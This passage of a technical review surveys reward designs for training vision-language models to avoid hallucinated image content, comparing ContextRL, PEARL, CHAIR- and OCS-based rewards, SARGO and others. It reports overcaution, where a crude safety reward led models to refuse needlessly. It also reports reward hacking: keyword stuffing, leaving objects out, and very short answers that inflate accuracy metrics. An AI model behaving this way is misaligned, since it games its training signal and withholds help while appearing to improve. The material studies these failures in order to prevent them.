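With a strict scorer, there are more questions on which every response fails, and GRPO learns nothing from those. ContextRL therefore lets the policy try again. The scorer writes a report of the mistakes in a failed response, leaving out the correct facts and the final answer. The policy then sees its failed response and the report in its prompt and answers again. If the new response passes, training uses it as though the policy had written it from the image and question alone. A filter removes new responses that refer to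 the earlier attempt. Retrying gave 8.56% of the questions a correct response that the first round had missed.

#### How well the scorer finds false positives

To test the scorer, Lu and colleagues collected about 30,000 false positives, which here means responses with the right final answer and faulty reasoning. They then measured how many of these each scorer rejected with different references:

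| Reference given to the scorer | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 51.25% |
| Dataset answer | 50.03% | 54.60% |
| Worked solution | 81.98% | 82.12% |

The dataset answer added less than four points. Every response in the test had the right answer, so comparing answers could not reveal the faults, and an exact-match program would have rejected none of the responses. Both scorers had the image and instructions to look for hallucinations, but without a solution they accepted nearly half of the faulty responses. With a solution, the 32B scorer did as well as one seven times its size.

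These numbers probably overstate the benefit of the solution because of how Lu and colleagues chose the test responses. They started from responses that the 32B scorer had rejected during training, when it had the solution, and kept those that the 235B model also rejected. The test therefore excludes any faulty response that the scorer accepted with the solution, even if a scorer with only the answer would have rejected it.

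Suppose a scorer with solutions catches 60 of 100 faulty responses, and a scorer with answers catches 50, including 35 of the same 60. The real gap is 10 points. If the test contains only those 60 responses, the first scorer gets 100% and the second gets 58%, so the gap appears to be 42 points.

The 82% result is also odd. The 32B scorer, with a solution in its prompt, had already rejected all of these responses, so the figure would have been 100% if its verdicts were perfectly stable. Some of them must have changed. This may be ordinary random variation, but it means the reward for a given response depends partly on chance.

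The labels seem sound, since the researchers checked 1,000 of the responses by hand and found real errors in 95.8%. But the test contains almost no good responses, so it cannot measure how often the scorer rejects them, and a scorer that rejected everything would get a perfect result. Rejecting good responses is a real risk with worked solutions, because a scorer may treat a different but valid method as a mistake. A better test would take a random sample of responses with right answers, have people label them as sound or faulty, and compare how often the scorer accepts faulty responses and rejects sound ones in each of the three conditions.

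Some of the reference solutions may also contain invented details, because a model wrote them and the main check was whether they reached the dataset answer. The horse response passed the same check. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy directly on the solutions, its accuracy on one part of HRBench8K, a test with high-resolution images, fell from 79.0% to 67.75%, and they acknowledge that some of the solutions were poor. ContextRL did not show the same drop, perhaps because the scorer could still check the image.

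The scorer benefits from a worked solution even though the same 32B model wrote it and could have derived everything in it from the image and the dataset answer. The solution probably helps in the same way as VCap's captions, by showing the scorer which details to check.

#### How common false positives are

ContextRL's single pass through the training data produced about 230,000 responses. The same two-model test classified 20,600 of them (8.9%) as false positives. The scorer accepted about 112,000 responses. If all of those had the right answer, roughly 15% of right-answer responses had faulty reasoning that both models flagged.

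The rate could be higher under an answer-only reward, because these responses came from a policy that lost reward for such errors throughout training. The count also leaves out any errors that either model missed.

#### What the solution adds to training

When Lu and colleagues repeated the training with the dataset answer in place of the worked solution, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 66.67 to 64.71. This is better evidence than the detection test because it doesn't depend on which test responses were selected. It is also some evidence that the scorer hasn't wrongly rejected many good responses, since that would probably have made the policy worse.

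Two benchmarks account for about two thirds of the loss:

| Benchmark | With solution | With answer only |
|---|---|---|
| We-Math | 64.48 | 58.19 |
| LogicVista | 60.40 | 55.93 |
| HRBench8K | 75.63 | 73.00 |
| SimpleVQA | 48.35 | 47.02 |
| HallusionBench | 64.20 | 63.13 |
| MMStar | 73.00 | 72.13 |
| MathVista | 78.90 | 78.60 |
| DynaMath | 68.42 | 69.64 |

We-Math and LogicVista test mathematics and logic, so worked solutions seem to help most with multi-step reasoning. On SimpleVQA and HallusionBench, the two benchmarks that focus on hallucination, the differences are only about one point, and the paper gives a single result for each version. It's also hard to tell from benchmarks like these whether the policy stopped inventing evidence, because many of their questions have a fixed answer that a model can get right even when its description is false.

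A separate experiment suggests that false positives reduce accuracy modestly. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 50,000 of its own responses with correct answers and varied the share that had faulty reasoning. Raising that share from 0% to 30% lowered the MathVista score from 78.6 to 77.0 and the We-Math score from 63.1 to 61.3, and barely changed the HRBench8K score. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores might not notice that almost a third of the training examples had faulty reasoning.

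### Reference answers and reward hacking

The July 2026 study by Yao and colleagues tests more directly whether a reference reduces reward hacking. Besides the crude reward that favoured refusals, they tried one that uses a reference answer, on models of four sizes.

The crude "outcome-only" reward uses the question's label (risky or benign) but has no reference answer. A refusal earns 3 points on a risky question and loses 1.5 on a benign one, while an answer loses 3 on a risky question and earns 1.5 on a benign one. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever the probability that a question is risky is above one third. In the training data, 36% of the questions were risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the question would average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. A small penalty for each word adds to the advantage of short refusals.

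The answer-aware reward adds a comparison with a reference response, written by a larger model:

3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points, however it uses them. This version also changes the balance between the points for refusing and for answering, then halves both. With these changes, a policy that always refuses scores about as well as one that always answers, before the word comparison's points are added. The comparison then favours answering, because most reference responses are answers rather than refusals.

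The table shows the share of responses that a judge model classed as hacking:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware with keyword evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward led to less reward hacking at every model size. Larger models also hacked less, but increasing model size did not eliminate it. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than those from before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward.

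These results provide little evidence about invented details. Most of the judge's criteria for hacking concern needless refusals, generic answers and excessive caution, and none specifically mentions false claims about the image. The outcome-only reward was designed to encourage refusals, so a large part of the improvement probably came from removing that incentive. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reference and how much from the new points for refusing. The judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, may share weaknesses with the smaller models from its family.

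### When a reward for visual evidence backfires

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to check the image as well. For each training image, a model listed the visible objects, people, attributes and actions, about 19 items on average. The reward then added a bonus and a penalty:

0.75 × √(share of listed items mentioned) − 1.6 × (share of content words found in neither the list nor the reference)

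This is meant to reward a response for describing what is there and penalise it for adding other things, but it only matches words. A policy can earn the bonus by naming the right objects in any order, even if it makes false claims about how they relate or ignores the question. This is known as keyword stuffing.

Under this formula, adding listed words can raise a response's score even if all its unsupported words remain. For example, a response might have 20 content words, of which 8 are unsupported and none is on the list. Adding ten listed words gives it a bonus of 0.54 and reduces the penalty for unsupported words by 0.21, because their share of the response falls from 40% to 27%. After the penalty for extra length, the score rises by about 0.66 points.

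Hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B model, and by 2.2 to 3.4 points across the four model sizes. The test had only 320 questions, so the 2B increase is about seven responses and could easily be chance, but increases at all four sizes are harder to explain that way. On a test set that included ambiguous questions, the 2B model's rate rose more, from 30.6% to 36.7%. Yao and colleagues blame keyword stuffing, which the formula makes plausible, but these rates cover every kind of hacking and don't measure keyword stuffing separately.

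A stronger check, tested on questions about charts, replaced the word matching with a vision-language model that checked whether the image supported the response's main claims. A well-supported response gained 1 point, a partly supported one gained 0.25, and an unsupported one lost 1. This time, adding visual evidence lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That may well be true, but their comparison changes the task along with the verifier. Charts contain exact labels and values, which may be easier to check than everyday photographs, and the chart questions did not involve the same conflict over refusals. The model that judged the evidence during training also measured hacking afterwards, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would look better than it was. To separate these effects,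 researchers would need to use both verifiers on the same task and have people, or an unrelated model, assess the results.

### PEARL: perception checks as a gate

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, also tests the policy's visual perception, but it doesn't reward the policy for mentioning objects in its reasoning. The test consists of separate questions about the image, and the results determine how much the main question contributes to training.

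GPT-4.1 writes these perception questions in advance, using the image, the main question and its dataset answer. They have short answers that a program can check, such as a label or a count. For the horse photograph, one might ask whether there is a horse behind the fence in the lower right corner. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The policy answers the whole list of perception questions five times, without writing out any reasoning.
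2. A program marks the answers and calculates the average share that are right, p.
3. If p is 0, training skips the main question for now.
4. Otherwise, the policy answers the main question five times, and GRPO calculates the advantages from the final answers as usual.
5. PEARL multiplies these advantages by p or by 0.5, whichever is smaller.

Four perception questions produce 20 answers to mark. A single right answer opens the gate, but the update on the main question is then a twentieth of its usual size. Ten right answers give the largest multiplier, 0.5. Keyword stuffing does not help here, because the wording of the reasoning does not affect p.

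PEARL keeps a direct reward, with a weight of 0.1, for answering the perception questions correctly. Only correct answers earn it, so it is harder to exploit than a bonus for keywords, though a policy can still get it by guessing on a yes/no question.

In tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over six reasoning benchmarks was 44.2 with ordinary GRPO and 47.9 with PEARL. Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

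| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answers only | 44.2 |
| Adding the reward for perception questions | 45.8 |
| Adding a filter for uninformative questions and removing the KL penalty | 46.7 |
| Adding the gate and the scaling | 47.9 |

The gate and scaling together contributed 1.2 points, about a third of the gain. They seem to depend on the direct reward for perception. When Zhang and colleagues set its weight to 0, the average was only 44.8, and at a weight of 1 it was 45.2. A small weight worked much better than either, although they tried only four values.

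Zhang and colleagues also generated a longer list of perception questions from a detailed description of each image. This list covered more of the scene, but the average dropped to 45.5, perhaps because many of the extra questions were irrelevant to the problem the policy had to solve.

These benchmarks score final answers, so, like the reward, they don't directly test perception. The breakdown of failures by type on WeMath is better evidence about perception, because it shows that PEARL reduced misreadings as well as mistakes in logic.

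The gate still can't identify individual responses that contain invented evidence. The value of p measures how well the policy reads an image on average, and PEARL applies it equally to all five responses to the main question. Suppose the policy correctly says in the perception check that there is no horse behind the fence, but one of its five responses describes a horse there and reaches the correct answer of four. That response gets the same advantage as one based on the real horses.

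## Checking named objects with annotations and detectors

PEARL tests perception with separate questions, whereas an object list can be used to check each response for invented objects. A program finds the objects named in the response and either looks each one up in the image's annotations or has a detector search the image for it. This takes few resources, but it covers only part of a response's content, and a policy trained on the simplest reward of this kind learns to describe almost nothing.

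### From a response to a score

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a couch and a remote control, and the policy writes "A puppy is lying on a couch beside a remote and a teddy bear." The program extracts four names, and a synonym list turns "puppy" into "dog". The annotations include all of them except the teddy bear, so CHAIR_i is 1/4, or 0.25.

Extracting object names can introduce errors, because a response can mention an object without claiming that it is there. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) therefore treats such mentions as a separate class. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) shows a description of a desert road with "no other vehicles or pedestrians". If the synonym list maps "pedestrian" to "person", a program that ignores the "no" will count this true statement as a hallucination.

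CHAIR_i also depends on whether the program counts every mention or only distinct objects. Compagnoni and colleagues count every mention, so a response that invents the same object twice is penalized twice. But repeated mentions of real objects also lower the score. If a response mentions a real dog five times and an invented ball once, CHAIR_i is only 0.17, whereas counting distinct objects gives 0.50.

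A more serious limit is that CHAIR checks only objects in COCO's 80 categories, and a detector trained only on those categories has the same limit. Lamps are not among the 80, so if a response mentions a lamp, the program ignores the mention whether or not the image contains one.

Open-vocabulary detectors avoid this limit by searching the image for any object name given as text. They return a confidence score for each object they find, and the program counts the object as present if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold lets more invented objects through, while a high one rejects more real objects that are small or partly hidden. Published systems have used thresholds of 0.25 and 0.7. A fork detected with a confidence of 0.35 would count as present under the first but not the second.

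Changing the threshold does not help when a detector misses an object altogether. *DASH* (2025) describes a manual check of one open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, using ten random images for each object. Most of its errors came from a few categories. In some images it missed clearly visible pots and faucets, and in others the resolution was too low to tell a barn from a house. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that every detector it tested missed both real objects and objects added by an image generator. Whether an object was missed depended more on its position than on what it was, and in some images a detector consistently missed objects in certain regions.

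Consistent errors are particularly harmful in a reward. With GRPO, the detector checks several responses to the same image, so if it misses a real faucet, every response that mentions the faucet loses reward. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows that detectors, including the open-vocabulary Grounding DINO, can also make the opposite mistake, labeling other things in the background as objects from the COCO categories with high confidence. A policy that invents the same object would then earn reward for it.

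In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduce detection errors by using two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. Their method counts an object as real if both detectors find it, counts it as hallucinated if neither does, and ignores it if they disagree. If each detector wrongly found 10% of absent objects, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly find only 1%. Their errors are probably not fully independent, since a small or blurred object is hard for any detector. Even so, training with both detectors left fewer hallucinations than training with either one alone.

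Checking names also leaves out counts, colours and relations. Checking against a list containing "horse" would not have caught the invented second pink horse in ContextRL's example. Open-vocabulary detectors accept phrases such as "pink horse", but they may not check the adjective reliably. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (2023) introduces a benchmark that tests for this weakness by making a detector choose between a correct description of an object and similar but false ones.

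### ViGoR: a detector combined with human feedback

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *ViGoR*, used human feedback to catch errors that a detector misses. They had the 7B LLaVA write five descriptions of each of 25,574 photographs. To score each description, they used Grounding DINO to search the image for each noun, with a threshold of 0.25, and a reward model to rate each sentence. They trained the reward model on 15,440 descriptions in which 15 professional annotators had marked the faulty sentences and the type of error, such as a wrong attribute or an incorrect relationship between objects.

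ViGoR adjusts the penalties from both scorers for how much each varies, adds them up, and keeps the description with the lowest total. It then deletes any sentence that mentions an object judged to be absent and trains LLaVA on the rest with supervised fine-tuning. LLaVA therefore learns only from the best of its own descriptions and receives no penalty for the others.

Yan and colleagues compared versions trained with either scorer or both. GPT-4V ranked descriptions of 300 COCO photographs by these three models and the original LLaVA, from 1 (best) to 4:

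| Reward | Hallucinations | Attributes | Level of detail | Average of seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Human feedback only | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.96 | 2.55 |
| Both | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

Four ranks without ties add up to 10, so LLaVA's average must have been about 3.2 overall and 3.0 for level of detail. All three rewards helped overall, but the human feedback alone hardly improved the level of detail. That may result from choosing the description with the smallest total penalty, since a shorter description has less room for errors.

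The combined reward ranked best on every criterion, but it is harder to tell from the table which errors each scorer removed. The detector-only model's average rank was between 2.25 and 2.30 on six of the seven criteria, including attributes and relationships, which the detector did not check. GPT-4V may have judged each description as a whole and ranked it similarly on every criterion. The "human feedback only" version also depended partly on the detector, because its reward model started from a LLaVA that Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned with the detector's scores.

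The sentence-by-sentence labels clearly helped. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, LLaVA scored 960 and ViGoR scored 1,309. When Yan and colleagues gave each description a single label based on whether it contained any faulty sentence, the score was only 1,027. On MMHal-Bench, ViGoR scored 1.6, LLaVA scored 1.3, and a version of LLaVA-RLHF without the extra supervised data scored 1.4. These gaps are too small to mean much because the test has only 96 questions.

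### Earning more by naming less

One reward for object accuracy is 1 − CHAIR_i, the share of named objects that are in the image. However, a policy can raise this share by leaving out every object it identifies with low confidence.

Suppose an image has eight annotated objects. A response that names only two of them has a CHAIR_i of 0 and gets the full reward of 1. A response that names seven of them and one invented object has a CHAIR_i of 0.125 and gets a reward of 0.875. Training would therefore favour the first response, although the second is much more useful.

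Nguyen and colleagues replace this reward with the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which is the F1 score for objects:

OCS = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision here is 1 − CHAIR_i, and recall is coverage. The two-object response has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an OCS of 0.40. The longer response has 0.875 for both, so its OCS is 0.875.

The two rewards also set different thresholds for guessing. With 1 − CHAIR_i, naming another object raises the expected reward only if the chance that it is present is higher than the response's current precision. A policy that has made no mistakes therefore lowers its expected reward by naming any object it is not certain of. With OCS, the chance only has to exceed half the current score. After naming two objects correctly, the policy gains on average from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right, and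 after the longer response, from any guess that is more than 44% likely. OCS thus prevents omission partly by rewarding guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both rewards on InstructBLIP, a model from 2023. They used PPO but trained only a short learned prompt and a small value layer, leaving the rest of the model frozen. On COCO, where object lists came from the dataset's annotations, the results were:

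| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| 1 − CHAIR_i | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| OCS | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

This is reward hacking. The model trained with 1 − CHAIR_i as its reward stopped naming most of the objects in the image, and its precision was only half a point higher than that of the model trained with OCS. A developer who looked only at CHAIR would have chosen the worse model.

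The paper reports reductions in hallucination of up to 41% on COCO and 29% on Visual Genome, which has denser annotations, but these figures are percentage points. In the main COCO comparison, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, a relative drop of about 70%. On Visual Genome, a similar measure fell from 72.0% to 43.0%, a relative drop of 40%. The paper gives no recall for Visual Genome, so some of that improvement could have come from captions leaving objects out.

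Average caption length also fell, from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant and invented details. The steady recall on COCO supports this explanation for the 80 categories, but it does not show whether the captions also lost true details outside them.

They then replaced the annotations with lists from two detectors, keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.7. CHAIR_s was 25.5% with YOLOv8 and 22.3% with the slightly more accurate YOLOv11, compared with 17.8% with annotations. Detectors can therefore provide most of the benefit, at least when their training data matches the test data, as it did here with COCO. The paper concludes that better detectors reduce hallucination further, but with one training run each, the difference between the two detectors could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't report recall for these models, which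 matters because a policy trained with such a high threshold could learn to leave out small objects.

Omission can also occur without a live reward. Compagnoni and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt, used a COCO detector to calculate CHAIR_i for both, and trained LLaVA 1.5 with DPO to prefer the answer with the lower score. This cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.0% to 14.7%, but coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. With a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, 18.4% of descriptions had a hallucination and coverage was 48.7%.

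That loss of coverage is much smaller than the collapse under PPO, probably because DPO trained only on answers the original model had written. If that model rarely gave near-empty answers, DPO could reinforce few of them. But the pairs also could not teach the policy to be thorough. A brief accurate answer and a detailed accurate answer both have a CHAIR_i score of 0, and Compagnoni and colleagues dropped every pair with equal scores, which removed almost 90% of the data.

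### SARGO: a reward with a coverage gate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, published in November, set a separate coverage target for each image. Before training, the policy writes a description of the image. C₀ is the share of annotated objects in that description, and C is the share in a new response. The reward measures any change relative to C₀:

loss = (C₀ − C)/C₀ if coverage has fallen, and 0 otherwise

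gain = (C − C₀)/(1 − C₀) if coverage has risen, and 0 otherwise

The accuracy score is

a = 1 − 0.7h − 0.3b

where h is the share of distinct named objects that are absent from the image, and b is 1 if there is at least one such object. These scores enter two penalties:

D_acc = 1 − (1 − loss) × a

D_cov = ½ + ½√loss − ½ × gain

The factor (1 − loss) is the coverage gate. If a response drops half of the original coverage, it receives only half of its credit for accuracy. The final reward is

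R = q × [1 − √((D_acc² + D_cov²)/2)]

where q is a quality gate between 0 and 1. It lowers the reward of responses that repeat phrases more than the original description did, or that are less than 35% as long. If the original had 200 words, 70 words are enough to avoid a length penalty, but a response of 35 words loses 71% of its reward.

To return to the image with eight objects, suppose that the policy's original description named six of them and that q is 1:

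| Objects in the new response | 1 − CHAIR_i | OCS | SARGO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Six correct | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Six correct, one invented | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Seven correct, one invented | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Seven correct | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The reward strongly discourages omission, but it can still favor guessing. A policy that has correctly named six objects gains on average from naming another if that object has more than about a 36% chance of being present. The response with seven correct objects and one invented object scores slightly higher than the one with six correct objects and no mistakes.

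### Using captions to weight individual words

GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage, even when the response correctly mentions broccoli but also mentions a fork that isn't in the image. SARGO uses captions and annotations again to distinguish the correct object from the false one.

After the policy has written a response, the same model reads it again with privileged context in its prompt. This context contains the image's object labels, its human captions and, where available, labels for background regions. For each token, SARGO calculates

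ρ = probability with the privileged context ÷ probability without it

Suppose "fork" had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it, but 0.06 with the captions in the prompt. Its ratio is 0.2, which SARGO raises to the minimum of 1/3. "Broccoli" goes from 0.40 to 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. SARGO then divides each ratio by the geometric mean of the response's ratios, which we assume is 1 here.

If the response has a positive advantage, training multiplies each token's advantage by that token's ratio, which reinforces "broccoli" more than "fork". If the advantage is negative, training divides it by the ratio instead. An advantage of −1 becomes −3 for "fork" and −0.67 for "broccoli", so training mostly discourages "fork", the invented object.

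SARGO applies these weights only if the response is above average on both total reward and accuracy, or below average on both. For example, a response might be perfectly accurate but have a low reward because it left out half the objects. Every token in that response keeps the same advantage, since the weights apply only to words the response contains and could not correct the omission.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 COCO images. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on Object HalBench. GRPO used the same reward as SARGO but no token weights. "Distillation" trained the policy to match the probabilities it produced when it had the privileged context.

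| Training | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 10.3 | 75.7 |
| Distillation | 55.7 | 10.1 | 74.8 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 10.3 | 75.3 |
| GRPO and distillation | 54.3 | 11.9 | 76.3 |
| SARGO | 34.7 | 5.8 | 75.9 |

Comparing the untrained model with the GRPO-trained one isolates the effect of the reward. GRPO lowered the share of responses with an invented object by almost ten points, but the share of invented objects among all those named (CHAIR_i) did not change. Since recall was also about the same, the policy must have named roughly as many invented objects as before, in fewer responses. The reward may have encouraged this, because in a response that names ten objects, the first invention lowers the accuracy score by 0.37, and replacing another real object with an invented one lowers it by only 0.07 more. On the other two models, GRPO did lower CHAIR_i, from 10.1%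 to 8.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 11.2% to 9.2% on Gemma3-4B.

Comparing GRPO with SARGO isolates the effect of the token weights, which nearly halved CHAIR_i without reducing recall. This is some of the best evidence that privileged context can do more than score a finished response. How training uses that context matters, because distillation had access to the same captions and annotations but barely helped, and adding it to GRPO cancelled most of the improvement. Distillation pushes the policy towards words that the captions make likely, regardless of whether the response earned a good reward.

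Li and colleagues do not report results for a version whose context includes the object labels but no captions, so it is unclear how much the captions themselves helped.

#### Removing parts of the method

Most of the reduction in responses with hallucinations came from weighting the negative advantages. When Li and colleagues applied weights only to responses with positive advantages, 47.9% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, about the same as with plain GRPO (46.4%). Adding the weights for negative advantages lowered this to 36.7%. Removing the rule that total reward and accuracy must agree raised CHAIR_i on Object HalBench from 5.8% to 7.4%.

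They also removed parts of the reward one at a time, again on Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Version | Object HalBench CHAIR_i | Object HalBench recall | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3 | 75.7 | 8.0 | 74.2 |
| Full SARGO | 5.8 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 76.2 |
| No accuracy term | 10.4 | 79.9 | 5.6 | 77.2 |
| No coverage term | 5.4 | 68.3 | 4.1 | 62.3 |
| No coverage gate | 6.0 | 70.4 | 4.1 | 69.8 |
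| No quality gate | 3.0 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 58.0 |

The last row shows a new version of the omission exploit. Without the quality gate, the policy wrote extremely short answers. Its CHAIR scores were the best in the table, and its recall on Object HalBench fell by only three points, so it would look like a clear success on that benchmark. But its coverage on AMBER fell by 18 points. Object HalBench uses COCO's categories, as the reward does, while AMBER has its own images and annotations. The policy seems to have learned to name the objects that counted towards its reward and leave out much of the rest.

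### Multiplying detector confidence by overlap with a reference

Another way to discourage omission is to combine a detector with a reference text. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, train a model called Geo-ADAPT to work out where a photograph was taken. In March 2026 they described a reward for the visual evidence in its reasoning:

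R = (mean detector confidence for the named entities) × |E ∩ E*| ÷ |E ∪ E*|

E is the set of entities in the response, and E* is the set in a model-written reference explanation. The fraction is the number of entities in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose a response names four entities, three of which are among the five in the reference, and Grounding DINO's average confidence is 0.5. The two sets contain six different entities, so the overlap is 3/6 and the reward is 3/6 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the response named only one entity from the reference, with a confidence of 0.9, the overlap would be 1/5 and the reward 0.18. The reward would be lower despite the higher confidence because the response leaves out most of the reference's entities.

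The product shares the main weakness of captions, because naming a real street sign that the reference leaves out lowers the overlap. Using the confidence directly avoids a threshold but gives a small real object a lower reward than a large one.

The reward also doesn't check the reasoning. In one example, Geo-ADAPT identifies a Cold Stone Creamery with the number 17510 next to a Paris Baguette, and infers that the photograph shows a particular shopping centre in Tampa. The coordinates shown with the image appear to be its true location and are about 40 kilometres from the model's answer, although Yu and colleagues present the example as a success. A detector could confirm the visible shops even if the conclusion is wrong.

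Removing this reward lowered the share of predictions within 25 kilometres of the true location from 45.3% to 43.7% on one benchmark. On the paper's own test set, accuracy in naming the city fell from 55.8% to 53.9%. These drops are modest evidence that the reward helps the model identify locations. Yu and colleagues also write that their method substantially reduces hallucinations, but they don't report a hallucination rate, so the ablation cannot support that claim.

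### Do the gains extend beyond the object list?

A policy trained with an object list should do well on a test that uses the same list. Object HalBench and THRONE, two of the paper's benchmarks, are close to such a test for SARGO. THRONE uses language models to identify which objects a response describes as present, but it covers only COCO's 80 categories.

AMBER is more independent. The widest check is the sentence-level hallucination ratio, for which GPT-4o-mini compares each description with Visual Genome's detailed annotations and identifies false statements. The table shows how much SARGO reduced each measure, as a percentage of its value before training:

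| Model | Object HalBench CHAIR_i | AMBER CHAIR | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 44% | 51% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49% | 24% | 28% |

The gains carried over fully to the other measures for the two Qwen models, but only about half of the gain did for Gemma. SARGO also raised AMBER coverage slightly for all three models, so it did not achieve these results by leaving out annotated objects. By contrast, plain GRPO lowered AMBER coverage on Qwen3-VL-4B from 74.2% to 71.5%, though it kept recall on Object HalBench almost unchanged.

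The reduction in false sentences is the strongest evidence that SARGO improved accuracy on more than the listed objects, because a sentence can also be false about a colour or an action. The captions used for the token weights often mention such details, which may explain the reduction. But Li and colleagues do not report response lengths, and the quality gate allows a policy to shorten its descriptions by almost two thirds without a length penalty. Some of the improvement could have come from simpler sentences that make fewer claims.

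The other methods have less evidence of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues used the same procedure to build the reward's object lists and to measure hallucination on Visual Genome, so their results there are not an independent check. Compagnoni and colleagues found mixed effects on general benchmarks. Their training raised LLaVA 1.5's MME perception score from 1,474 to 1,519 but lowered the newer LLaVA-MORE's from 1,532 to 1,413.

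Peng and colleagues trained on pairs of single sentences. In each pair, the preferred sentence named objects that both detectors had found, and the other named an absent object. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA 1.5's responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. The main comparison does not include AMBER's coverage score, so it is hard to tell how much the model left out. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and questions where language habits can mislead a model, accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 47.6%.

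## Training when no captions, answers or annotations exist

Most images come with no reference captions, answers or annotations. A kitchen photograph uploaded by a user, for example, has no captions or object labels. Dataset answers exist only for narrow questions, so they don't cover a request such as "How could I make this room look bigger?" Specialised images can be harder still. Radiologists routinely write reports on chest X-rays, but a photograph of a worn machine part may have no expert description, and an ordinary annotator could not write a reliable one.

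A policy that has finished training can work without captions. LLaVA-RLHF never had them in its prompt, so an uncaptioned photograph makes no difference to it. Its reward model did have captions. If a developer kept using that reward model after training, for example to pick the best of several answers before the user sees one, it would have to score answers about uncaptioned photographs without an input that its training relied on.

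Sun and colleagues' reward model was 65% accurate with captions in its prompt. Without them it might do nearly as well or much worse, depending on how much it had learned to rely on them. Experiments with other scorers suggest some loss is likely. ContextRL's scorer, for example, caught fewer faulty responses without a worked solution. That scorer was a general model following instructions, and a reward model trained with captions could lose more accuracy.

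One remedy would be to omit captions from some of the reward model's training examples, so that it learns to score responses with or without them. Another would be to have a model caption the user's photograph, but any object that model invented would count as evidence. Several research groups have instead developed reference-free rewards, which use no human captions, dataset answers or object annotations, or have tried to reduce the need for these.

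### Reward models trained on labelled sentences

A reward model can learn to detect hallucinations from labelled examples, after which it needs only the image and the response. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used human labels for this, collected in a dataset called M-HalDetect. They had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators then marked each part of a description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning a subjective remark, such as that a street shows the vibrancy of urban life.

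The reward model is a copy of InstructBLIP that classifies each sentence. To score a whole description, Gunjal and colleagues took the probability that each sentence contains no hallucination and averaged the negative logarithms, so a lower score is better. For example, three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have negative logarithms of 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20, which average 0.51.

They didn't use this score for reinforcement learning. Instead, they sampled up to 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the best score. People then checked the results on 50 new photographs:

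| InstructBLIP's description | Share of factual content that was true |
|---|---|
| Without selection | 71% |
| Best of 16 | 82% |
| Best of 64 | 87% |
| Worst of 64 | 53% |

False content fell by 55%, from 29% to 13%. The reward model also helped with descriptions from models not used in its training. Using it to choose the best of 16 descriptions raised the share of true content from 48% to 71% for mPLUG-Owl and from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA.

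Choosing among 64 descriptions tests a reward model much less severely than reinforcement learning does, because InstructBLIP could have written any of them without further training. Even so, Gunjal and colleagues found that a version of the reward model that counted analysis as accurate gave subjective remarks very high scores. A policy trained on those scores could exploit this by filling its descriptions with comments about the atmosphere, which are hard to prove wrong. For selection, they used a version that treats analysis as a separate class, and they considered the problem less serious there.

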